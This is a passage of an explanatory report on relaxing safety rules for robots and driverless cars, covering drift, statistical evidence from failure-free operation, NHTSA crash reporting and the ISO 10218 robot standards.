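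1. Before deployment, the disconnection safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Given the assumed reliability of the other safeguards, the aircraft runs off the runway about 1.6 times in 100,000 taxi operations. Denney and Pai treat this as the approved baseline.
2. To free the runway sooner, the operator allows the aircraft to stray further before the system disconnects. By the original definition, the safeguard then fails in four of the next ten operations. Adding these results to the tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%.
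3. The same four failures suggest that something hides the runway markings more often than expected, in 6.7% of operations instead of 5%. With both updates, the risk rises to 2.4 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the baseline. It remains in the "low" category of the standard risk table, so the change still looks acceptable.
4. The operator also lets the emergency brakes engage later. The risk rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the baseline, and exceeds the safety target.

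Even at that level, the aircraft has about a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations in these conditions without leaving the runway. An operator who watched only for accidents would probably conclude that both changes were safe.

The 1.49 figure exaggerates the effect of the first relaxation. The safeguard's own failure rate rose from 25% to 28.6%, a factor of only 1.14. Much of the remaining increase comes from the new estimate for hidden markings, which reflects a change in the surroundings. Denney and Pai distinguish this kind of change from practical drift. Ten operations are also too few to show much, since the fall from 75% to 71% is smaller than the standard deviation of either estimate, which is about seven percentage points.

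Denney and Pai's method of tracking risk is more useful than their numbers. They keep counting failures by the original definition, even after the operator has loosened the setting. They also divide the current risk by the approved baseline, not by the risk of the previous version, and plot this ratio over time. A rising line is a sign of drift, even if each change looks small.

### The hindsight objection

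Most of the evidence for drift comes from studying accidents. Investigators know how events ended, so they can pick out the decisions that led there, which the people making those decisions could not do. Dekker, who considers drift a major danger in aviation, acknowledges that the flaws are easy to find only after the crash.

Studying only accidents also creates a selection problem, because broken rules are common whether or not an accident follows. Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear power plants, so investigators can nearly always find a broken rule. If 900 of 1,000 factories had loosened a safeguard and ten of the 1,000 had an accident, about nine of those ten would have loosened one even if the loosening had no effect. An investigator who visited only those ten would see a striking pattern. To find out whether loosening safeguards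 causes accidents, the investigator would also have to study the factories that had none.

Accidents may not refute a mistaken theory of safety because, as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out, people can explain an accident afterwards as fitting a theory they already hold. A simulation avoids this problem. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer model that reproduced the drift Rasmussen predicted. This shows that the assumed pressures are enough to cause drift, but not how often real organisations drift under them.

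However, there were some warnings before the accidents. Leveson reports that an audit at Bhopal two years earlier had found alarms and gas-cleaning equipment that were inadequate or did not work, and Union Carbide did not make sure that anybody fixed them. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the low temperatures but, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, did not have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. These cases do not show how many similar warnings were false alarms, but they do show that some people recognized the danger beforehand.

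A second part of the objection is that experience makes machines safer. High-pressure steam engines exploded often in the early nineteenth century, and accident rates fell rapidly once engineers understood what happened inside the boiler. Some researchers also argue that certain organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, stay safe because they learn from small incidents and have plenty of backup. Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations know their technology almost completely and leave slack for mistakes. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to correct an error in time. NASA, by contrast, still did not fully understand why foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank after studying it for two decades.

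By this reasoning, experience is a better guide for a robot arm that repeats one task in a closed cell than for a driverless car on unfamiliar roads. But confidence alone does not show that people have learned anything. NASA's engineers also thought they were learning when a flight after a repair had less damage.

### Telling drift from learning

A company has better grounds for relaxing a safeguard if it has measured whatever causes the harm and found less danger than it expected. A lack of accidents is much weaker evidence because it puts only a loose upper limit on a rare risk. About a year after the aircraft type in the Alaska Airlines case entered service, its manufacturer received reports that the threads were wearing much faster than predicted, but the maintenance intervals later grew anyway. Dekker notes that nobody required mechanics to record the wear they measured, although those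 records could have shown whether the longer intervals were safe.

Leveson suggests choosing the warning signs in advance. Decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs and minor leaks, have produced little progress, and telling staff to watch for "weak signals" is unworkable because most such signals mean nothing. Engineers should instead list the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends. For each one that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, they should decide what would show that it was weakening and what to do then. Choosing the signs before an accident answers much of the hindsight objection, but it does not help with assumptions that nobody has noticed.

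For example, the protective field of the robot arm with the laser scanner originally extended 0.4 m further than a person could walk before the arm stopped. Shortening the field by 0.3 m reduces this margin to 0.1 m. If the factory records the margin whenever the arm stops for somebody, the next reviewer can see, before anybody fits a heavier gripper or is hurt, that three quarters of it has gone.

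The measurement also has to cover the right hazard. Herrera and Hovden (2008) cite the oil company BP, which used injuries to individual workers to judge the safety of its industrial processes. A low rate of trips and falls gives little information about the risk of an explosion. People outside the organisation may also notice problems that its own indicators miss. In healthcare, *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* (Wiig et al., 2024) proposes using patients' accounts to detect drift earlier. Accounts from workers beside a robot cell, or pedestrians on a robotaxi route, could be used in a similar way.

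Finally, somebody has to act on the results, which did not happen after the Bhopal audit. An expiry date on each relaxation, or a combined review of several changes, would at least force somebody to compare the current risk with the level the regulator first approved.

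## What past safe operation shows after the rules change

A company that wants a safety rule relaxed usually points to the hours or miles its robots have operated without hurting anyone. The value of that record depends on its length and on how closely the old conditions resemble those the relaxed rule would allow.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a driverless car has the same small probability *p* of causing a death in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

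e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so *pn* = 2.996 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 miles without a death, for example, the limit is one death per 1,000 miles. As Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, this means that if the true rate were any higher, there would be at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. The limit is the same whether the car is perfectly safe or has just been lucky.

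Researchers in this field commonly use the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no worse than that. The 2024 rate was slightly higher, at about 1.2, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take five years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that they were no worse than the average human driver. Showing that they were 100 times safer would take 25 billion miles.

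Less demanding targets are within reach. If a farm or factory vehicle may fail once in 1,000 miles, 3,000 clean miles are enough.

The formula assumes that miles are independent, but miles driven on the same day share the same weather, traffic and software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept independence as a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. However, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that it can be the most optimistic assumption consistent with what an assessor believes. A long run without failures may only mean that the car has been driving in easy conditions. If the assessor cannot rule this out, further failure-free testing can eventually reduce confidence in the car.

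### When the new miles differ from the old ones

Suppose the company has driven 100 million miles in cities and 5 million on motorways, all without a death, and now wants permission for unlimited motorway driving. It could pool all the miles or count the motorway miles separately.

| Evidence | Clean miles | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| City only | 100 million | 3.0 |
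| City and motorway pooled | 105 million | 2.9 |
| Motorway only | 5 million | 60 |

The limit on the motorway death rate is 21 times weaker than the pooled one. Pooling is valid for a fleet that keeps doing about 95% of its driving in cities, but relaxing the rules would change that mix. If half the future miles are on motorways, the same clean record only supports a limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about ten times the pooled figure.

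Once the fleet grows to 50 million motorway miles a year, the pooled limit suggests at most 1.4 deaths a year, but the motorway miles driven so far are too few on their own to rule out 30. This doesn't show that motorways are dangerous, and the true death rate there could be lower than in the city.

*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the probability of failure separately for each situation instead of pooling the data, so that plentiful data from some situations doesn't hide how little there is from others. However, each estimate then relies on less data. If the company split its 105 million miles equally among 20 situations, the upper limit for each would be about 57 deaths per 100 million miles, too high for any of the results to be much use alone.

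Engineers have reason to think that a car's city miles are some evidence of how safely it will drive on motorways, since it uses the same brakes, sensors and software on both. It is hard to judge how much weight to give that reasoning.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, the assessor's beliefs before the road test expressed as probabilities, and updates it with the test results. The prior can draw on simulations, inspections and experience with similar systems. Normally the assessor must give a probability for every possible failure rate. When a test produces no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

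*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then gives the result from the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues give an example in which the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than the average driver of 2013. Before the road test, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The test is of a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as that average driver. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability on a car that only just meets the goal and 10% on a car that is only just worse than the average driver. The 10% goes on a car only just worse because such a car can easily produce a clean record, while a much more dangerous one probably would not.

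If *ε* is the goal and *p* is the average driver's rate, *n* clean miles change the odds in favour of the safe car as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.11, which takes 69 million clean miles. An assessor who starts only 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9, which must rise by a factor of 171. That takes 476 million clean miles, far more than the 275 million given by the simple formula.

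The shorter test therefore depends on the strength of the earlier evidence. If simulations and inspections do not justify 90% confidence, 69 million miles are not enough. Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt can matter. If 90% of newly certified airliner types had an accident no more than once in ten million flights, but the other 10% had one in every hundred, a passenger on a new type would face a risk of an accident of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10%.

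Under this method, the assessor in the example can also never conclude that the car is better than its design goal, however far it drives without a death, because nothing in the prior supports a stronger claim. Deaths make the test much harder to pass. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, a company would need about 5 billion miles by the classical method and 79 billion by the conservative one.

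Some developers instead cite as evidence a fall in *disengagements*, when control passes from the software to the human test driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues reject this as a basis for safety decisions. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may intervene less often, even when they should. A company that expects regulators to judge it by disengagements also has a reason to reduce them, even in ways that don't make the car safer.

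### The "no worse than before" assumption

Zhao, Salako and colleagues extend the method to a car that moves from one city to another. The car has driven 69 million clean miles in City A, enough for the claim in the example. The company believes that City B is no more dangerous. How far the car must drive in City B before the company can make the same claim there depends on how sure the assessor is of that belief:

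| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If there is no doubt, every mile in City A counts as a mile in City B. A doubt of only 1% adds 19 million miles, more than a quarter of the original test. The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old version as City A and the new version as City B.

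In the last row, City B needs more miles than City A did, even though the car already has a good record. This is because the assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence in the car's performance in City A, but has only a rather doubtful comparison with City A to go on for City B.

A longer clean record in City A can increase the amount of testing needed in City B. Zhao, Salako and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. An enormous clean record can mean either that the car is safe everywhere or that City A is exceptionally easy. If the assessor has left open the possibility that City B is worse, a longer record in City A eventually makes the second explanation more likely.

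If the assumption is false, the calculation won't show it. An assessor who is certain that City B is no worse will approve the move without any test miles there, and the first evidence against the assumption may be a death. Conservative inference protects against optimistic details that the assessor never considered, but not against an optimistic belief that the assessor has entered as a fact.

Regulators make similar assumptions in many fields. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, list rules for railways, medical devices and industrial electronics that accept a new system if it is at least equivalent to an existing one. They point out that these rules do not specify how much weight to give a judgement of equivalence when new evidence arrives. Assessors therefore tend either to reuse the old evidence in full or to discard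 it.

Their paper, from August 2026, offers something in between. In its example, a car that has driven in a city during winter will now drive there in summer with the same software. Difficult scenarios, such as rain in heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. On that basis, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 in summer.

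After 200 clean summer scenarios, the conservative confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it as much, so each winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a direct test. The benefit then levels off, because more winter driving cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is comparable.

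These figures come from a numerical example, not from cars on a road. The method also covers only changes in surroundings, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for later work. The evidence for the 90% is a more basic problem, because counting difficult scenarios shows only how often known problems occur. Summer may also bring hazards that winter did not, such as crowds of cyclists, and less rain does not show how the car will cope with them. In the earlier notation for specification gaps, "no worse than before" takes little account of the set *N* of newly created hazards, which often cause the trouble when a rule is relaxed.

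### Enlarging a fleet in stages

A company can also make its safety claim in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes that the company show only that an accident is unlikely during the next limited period, rather than that the vehicle type meets a lifetime accident rate. If that period passes safely, the record supports a claim about a longer one.

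The method starts from the assessor's confidence that the automated system has no dangerous design fault. If the assessor is 90% confident of this and the company wants to operate for five times as long as it already has, the conservative calculation gives at least a 94% chance of no accident during that time. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that the record supports the "confidence horizon".

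The worst case is again a moderately faulty system, because a terrible one would already have crashed and an almost perfect one would probably survive the next period too. In this example, the moderately faulty system had about a 70% chance of surviving the past period and has a 17% chance of surviving the next one. After the clean record, the probability that the fleet has such a fault is about 7%. Multiplying that by the 83% chance that the fault then causes an accident gives a risk of 6%.

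A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster, because more vehicles are driving each month. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Let *k* be the future operation that the record supports, as a multiple of past operation. After *t* years, the horizon in calendar time is

(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × *t*

The table shows what one year without an accident supports if the company wants 95% confidence that the next period will also be accident-free.

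| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Horizon with a constant fleet | Horizon with a steadily growing fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 0.4 years |
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 93% | 10 years | 2.3 years |
| 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

In the bottom row, the assessor needed 95% confidence at the start to end up with 95%, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The record of safe operation adds most to confidence when the next step is small.

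Bishop and colleagues use the formula to plan a fleet of machines for a controlled site such as a mine. If five vehicles run for two years and ten more then start work every month, the horizon falls to ten months. If the company instead adds only three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A regulator could use this kind of calculation to set how fast a fleet may grow.

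The method applies only if the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same, and the past is a fair sample of the future. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that one test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will drive. They think a high probability of no design fault is plausible for a simple safety system in a mine, a factory or a metro, but not for a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic. For such cars, they suggest using the method only in early operation, during the short periods between software updates.

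A single accident invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable early in operation, because a car that is safe enough to crash less than once in 100 million kilometres is very unlikely to crash in the first 100,000. But even an acceptably safe car will crash eventually if the fleet drives far enough, and the method gives no guidance on what to do then.

### What a failure record has to contain

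Once failures occur, the details in the record matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) studies a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a real danger. The paper compares an assessor whose log distinguishes these two failures with one whose log records only that a failure occurred.

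Until the monitor fails, both assessors need the same number of correct decisions to reach the same confidence. After one failure, the numbers they need can be very different. In one example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor whose log records the type of failure then needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as the assessor with the vague log. Under weaker starting beliefs, the assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain it.

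The reason is that acceptable software might almost never make one of the two mistakes, so a failure of that type is strong evidence that the software is not acceptable. An assessor who does not know which mistake occurred will miss this and be too optimistic, even when using a method designed to be conservative. For incomplete logs, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keeping the worst result.

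The reliability targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad do not translate the monitor's errors into crashes. They also assume that someone can tell whether each intervention was necessary. This is hard when the car brakes and nothing happens, because the analyst has to work out what would have happened otherwise. But whatever the exact numbers, a count of crashes that leaves out their causes may support a weaker claim than it seems to.

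### Waymo's record against human drivers

Deaths are so rare that companies with fleets usually compare more frequent outcomes. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has published the best-known comparisons. A 2025 comparison by its own safety researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, covers 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January of that year.

The researchers compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities. They reported that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

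This is much stronger evidence than a short clean record, because human drivers would have caused many injuries over the same distance. It is weak evidence about deaths, because at the average US rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would only support an upper limit of 5.3 per 100 million miles.

The human benchmark also needs adjustment because many drivers never report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report almost every contact. Researchers therefore have to estimate the missing human crashes, though underreporting affects serious crashes less. Matching cities and road types removes some differences in driving difficulty, but Waymo still chose where and when its cars drove. Crash records from ordinary streets also don't show how safe the cars are on motorways, to which Waymo has since extended its service.

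The comparison combines crash reports that Waymo must file with the US government and mileage that it publishes voluntarily. A change in the reporting rules can therefore change the apparent safety record even if the cars drive as before.

### How reporting rules shape the evidence

In 2021, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver must stay attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several requirements from 16 June 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a law-firm summary, describes some of the earlier requirements.

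| Matter | Before the amendment | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within one day | Report within five days |
| Crash whose only serious result is that a vehicle needs towing | Report for both kinds of system | Report only for automated driving systems |
| Minor damage involving an automated driving system | Report monthly, whatever the cost | Report monthly if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle |
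| Several companies responsible for the same vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |
| No crashes in a month | File a report anyway | No report |
| Updates | At fixed intervals | Only when important information changes |

The damage threshold mainly excludes cases in which another driver bumps into a stationary automated car. Companies must still report crashes in which an air bag inflates, for both kinds of system. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

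These changes make it difficult to compare years. Suppose a fleet has 100 reportable crashes a year under the old rules, and 30 of them are gentle bumps from other vehicles. Under the new rules, which exclude those bumps, the fleet would report 70. Its reported crashes would fall by 30% even though the same number of crashes happened.

In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA responded to 14 public comments and kept the new rules unchanged. The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down 39% from 31,319. It expects reports of about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving Level 2 systems.

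### The audit of Tesla's reports

The evidence also depends on companies reporting crashes on time. On 10 October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had opened an audit. NHTSA had found numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes, although its order required companies to report some crashes within one day of learning of them and others within five. The letter lists more than 100 reports for Tesla to explain.

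NHTSA asked when Tesla first learned of each crash and who discovered it. Preliminary information suggested that faulty communication equipment in the cars had delayed some of the data, and NHTSA requested a list of every system failure since August 2021 that might have affected reporting. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered. NHTSA did not conclude in the letter that Tesla had broken the law.

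Missing reports make the upper limit on the failure rate look lower than it should be, by a predictable amount. If a company reports only 80% of its failures, a record with no reported failures supports a limit of 3/(0.8*n*), which is 25% higher than the 3/*n* that complete reporting would support. If a reviewer counts no failures but one report is still on its way, the correct limit is about 4.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Late reports are most misleading just after a rule is relaxed, when a reviewer wants to know whether the change has caused harm and the newest crashes may not yet be in the data.

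### The dispute over fewer reports

The US government presented the amendment as part of a plan to introduce automated vehicles faster. *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, in the journal of an association of state transport officials (AASHTO), quotes the transport secretary's promise to "slash red tape". NHTSA says its staff have read thousands of reports since 2021 and found that those about minor bumps rarely lead to useful investigations. Receiving fewer of these reports would let staff spend more time on severe crashes. It also says that duplicate reports and monthly statements that nothing had happened gave staff no new information about safety.

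In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports calls mandatory reporting essential to the regulator's work. Most of the comments NHTSA received supported keeping the reporting order, but several asked for more information than it collects.

The most detailed criticism is a June 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed. The senators object that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. They also want companies to report incidents that don't involve a crash, such as cars blocking emergency crews, passing stopped school buses or narrowly missing pedestrians.

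The letter's main example is Tesla's safety claims. According to the letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, Tesla compared crashes that inflated air bags in its own cars with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the average car on US roads, which is much older. Tesla counted a crash against its driver-assistance system only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a crash to correct the system's mistake, the crash would appear in the federal data but not in Tesla's figures.

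In response to the demand for mileage data, NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates, and it also uses complaints and news reports. It decided against requiring reports of near misses because they would add to the companies' workload.

This position is reasonable for finding defects, because one report of a car that fails to notice a pedestrian can justify an investigation, however far the fleet has driven. But someone deciding whether to relax a rule needs a failure rate, and without mileage there is no *n* to put in 3/*n*. Total mileage for the whole fleet would not be enough, because someone reviewing a motorway permit needs the motorway mileage.

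Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automated system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written description of the crash. The senators complain that Tesla regularly does so. NHTSA still sees this information, but without it outside researchers cannot separate crashes under old software from those under new, or crashes in permitted conditions from others. They would need to make those distinctions to check whether a car had become more dangerous after a change.

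NHTSA can require more from a particular company, as it did with the reporting conditions it set for Zoox, a robotaxi maker it exempted from some vehicle standards. It plans to turn the general order into a permanent regulation, which may let the public comment on the order's scope. Otherwise, the current version will expire in April 2028.

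## Industrial robots: from fences to speed and force limits

Robot arms came into regular use in US factories in the 1970s, and most of them worked inside cages or fenced cells. The first US death involving a robot happened at a car plant in 1979. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker and kept running, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes.

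People near a robot arm that cannot detect them are safe only while they stay out of its reach. ISO 13857, the standard for fences, therefore sets dimensions that stop anyone from reaching over or around a fence, as *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains. The standard does not cover parts flying out, which a fence may also stop.

### How the standard changed

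ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators. ISO published Part 1 in 2006, then revised it and added Part 2 in 2011. It supplemented them in 2016 with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on shared workspaces, and published new editions of both parts in 2025. The table relies mainly on *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares the texts chapter by chapter.

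| Document | What it newly allowed | What it required in return |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2011) | People and moving robots in the same space, by any of four methods | A risk assessment and reliable safety controls, but few details for each method |
| ISO/TS 15066 (2016) | Contact with a moving robot, up to stated limits | Force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, and a formula for separation distance |
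| ISO 10218 (2025) | Shared work as an ordinary use of robots, and less reliable safety controls on small, slow arms | A binding separation formula, contact measurements, cybersecurity and many more safety functions |

The first of the four methods keeps the robot stationary, with its power on, while a person is in the shared space. In the second, a person guides the arm by hand. The third, speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot as people approach. The fourth, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but restricts how hard.

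The 2011 edition named these methods in one brief passage. For the next five years, an integrator could follow the standard and let a robot touch people, although the standard gave no figure for how hard the contact could be. Integrators still had to assess the risk, but they had no agreed limit to assess it against until ISO/TS 15066 supplied one in 2016. The 2025 edition, which absorbed most of that specification, took nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

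Roberta Nelson Shea led the group that wrote the new edition and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for workspaces shared with people. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea explains that a finished robot cell must protect people but can do so without a fence, using other safeguards, including the robot's own safety functions. The new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 such functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

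Some of the additions address hazards in the example of the factory that removed one side of its fence. One limits the arm's stopping time, which would help when somebody fits a heavier gripper. Another controls restarting, which matters if a person is still inside the cell but out of the scanner's view. Part 2 also increases from 10 to 22 the number of tasks an integrator must consider, adding work such as reinstallation and disposal.

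The 2025 edition also relaxes one requirement, the reliability of safety controls on small, slow robots. Engineers grade this reliability by "performance level", from PL a, the lowest, to PL e. The 2011 edition generally required PL d, which permits up to one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition accepts PL b, which permits up to one per 100,000 hours, for "Class I" robots. These have a moving arm of no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 N (roughly the weight of a 5 kg object) and move no faster than 250 mm per second.

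Accepting ten times as many failures makes sense if each does much less harm, as it should when a small, blunt arm bumps into somebody. But the class covers the arm without its tool. A blade pushed with a force of 50 N can cause a serious cut, so the integrator still has to assess whatever the arm will hold.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the new edition to raise engineering costs even for simple installations, which may discourage companies from using shared workspaces unnecessarily. They expect less disruption for the leading manufacturers, many of which already follow the new requirements. Nelson Shea expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

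### Speed and separation monitoring

With this method, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance between them is the sum of four parts:

minimum distance = human travel + robot travel before braking + stopping distance + margins

Human travel covers the whole time until the robot stands still, including the time it takes to react. If *v* is the robot's speed, *r* its reaction time, *b* its braking time and *m* the margins, all in metres and seconds, then for a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot that brakes evenly:

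minimum distance = 1.6(*r* + *b*) + *vr* + *vb*/2 + *m*

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds, and the margins total 0.2 m. In the second column of figures, the robot moves twice as fast but decelerates at the same rate, so braking takes 0.6 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
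| Robot travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Minimum distance** | **1.09 m** | **2.12 m** |

Doubling the robot's speed quadruples its stopping distance, but nearly half of the extra 1.03 m of separation is needed because the person can walk for 0.3 seconds longer before the robot stops. A company that speeds up a robot without enlarging its scanner's field therefore loses protection in two ways. The factory with the open fence could leave the robot's own travel out of its calculation only because it measured the field from the furthest point the arm could reach.

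The margins allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a body can get past a sensor before the sensor responds. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the rule for light curtains from a related standard, ISO 13855. The extra distance in millimetres is 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects of 30 mm needs another 128 mm, because fingers can pass between the beams before anything blocks one.

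ISO 13855 also sets the approach speed at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, but neither speed covers running. A person running at 3 m/s would travel 1.2 m before the slower robot in the table stopped, which would increase the minimum distance from 1.09 m to 1.65 m. The integrator therefore has to consider whether people might run near the robot, for example towards an exit.

The robot can slow gradually instead of stopping abruptly. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, its speed fell steadily as a person crossed the warning field. If the warning field ended 2.1 m from the robot and the protective field ended 1.1 m from it, the robot would run at half speed when the person was 1.6 m away.

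Even so, the method can stop a robot when nobody is in danger. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute many of these stops to the assumption that a person keeps moving at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the two would come if the robot had to stop. They tested two versions in simulation and on a real arm, and the better one strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other.

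That result shows how well the robot keeps working, but not that fewer people would get hurt. The approach also makes safety depend on another measurement, because a person who is slowing down can speed up again, and the controller must detect this in time.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows for contact between the robot and a person. ISO/TS 15066 set the limits at levels that should not cause injury, based on people's sensitivity to pain, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes. The limits depend on the body region and on whether the contact is *transient*, where the robot strikes a body part that can move away, or *quasi-static*, where it traps the body part against something such as a table.

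The specification models the body part as a spring. If *F* is the highest permitted force and *k* the stiffness of the spring, the body part may absorb no more than

*E* = *F*²/(2*k*)

The model assumes the worst case, in which all the energy of the collision goes into the body. The permitted speed *v* then follows from

½*μv*² = *E*, with 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

Here *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part, and *m*ᵣ is the mass of the robot's load plus half the mass of its moving parts.

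In an example with invented numbers, the permitted force on a body part is 200 N, and the body part has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. The permitted energy is then 0.8 joules. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 10 kg and may move at up to 0.45 m/s. If the factory gives the same arm a 12 kg load, the permitted speed falls to 0.35 m/s. If the arm keeps its old speed, it exceeds the limit, although nobody has changed the arm or its software.

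A new tool can matter even more, because the limits cover pressure as well as force. A force of 100 N produces a pressure of 25 N/cm² when spread over 4 cm², but 1,000 N/cm² on an edge with an area of 0.1 cm². *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that manufacturers round the edges of arms for shared workspaces to keep the pressure down. Rounded edges give little protection if the arm is holding a screwdriver or a sheet of metal.

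A new task can also change the kind of contact. An arm that moves parts through open space may only push somebody aside, but the same arm working just above a bench can trap a hand. The arm may also move at head height, and the 2025 edition requires a specific assessment of that.

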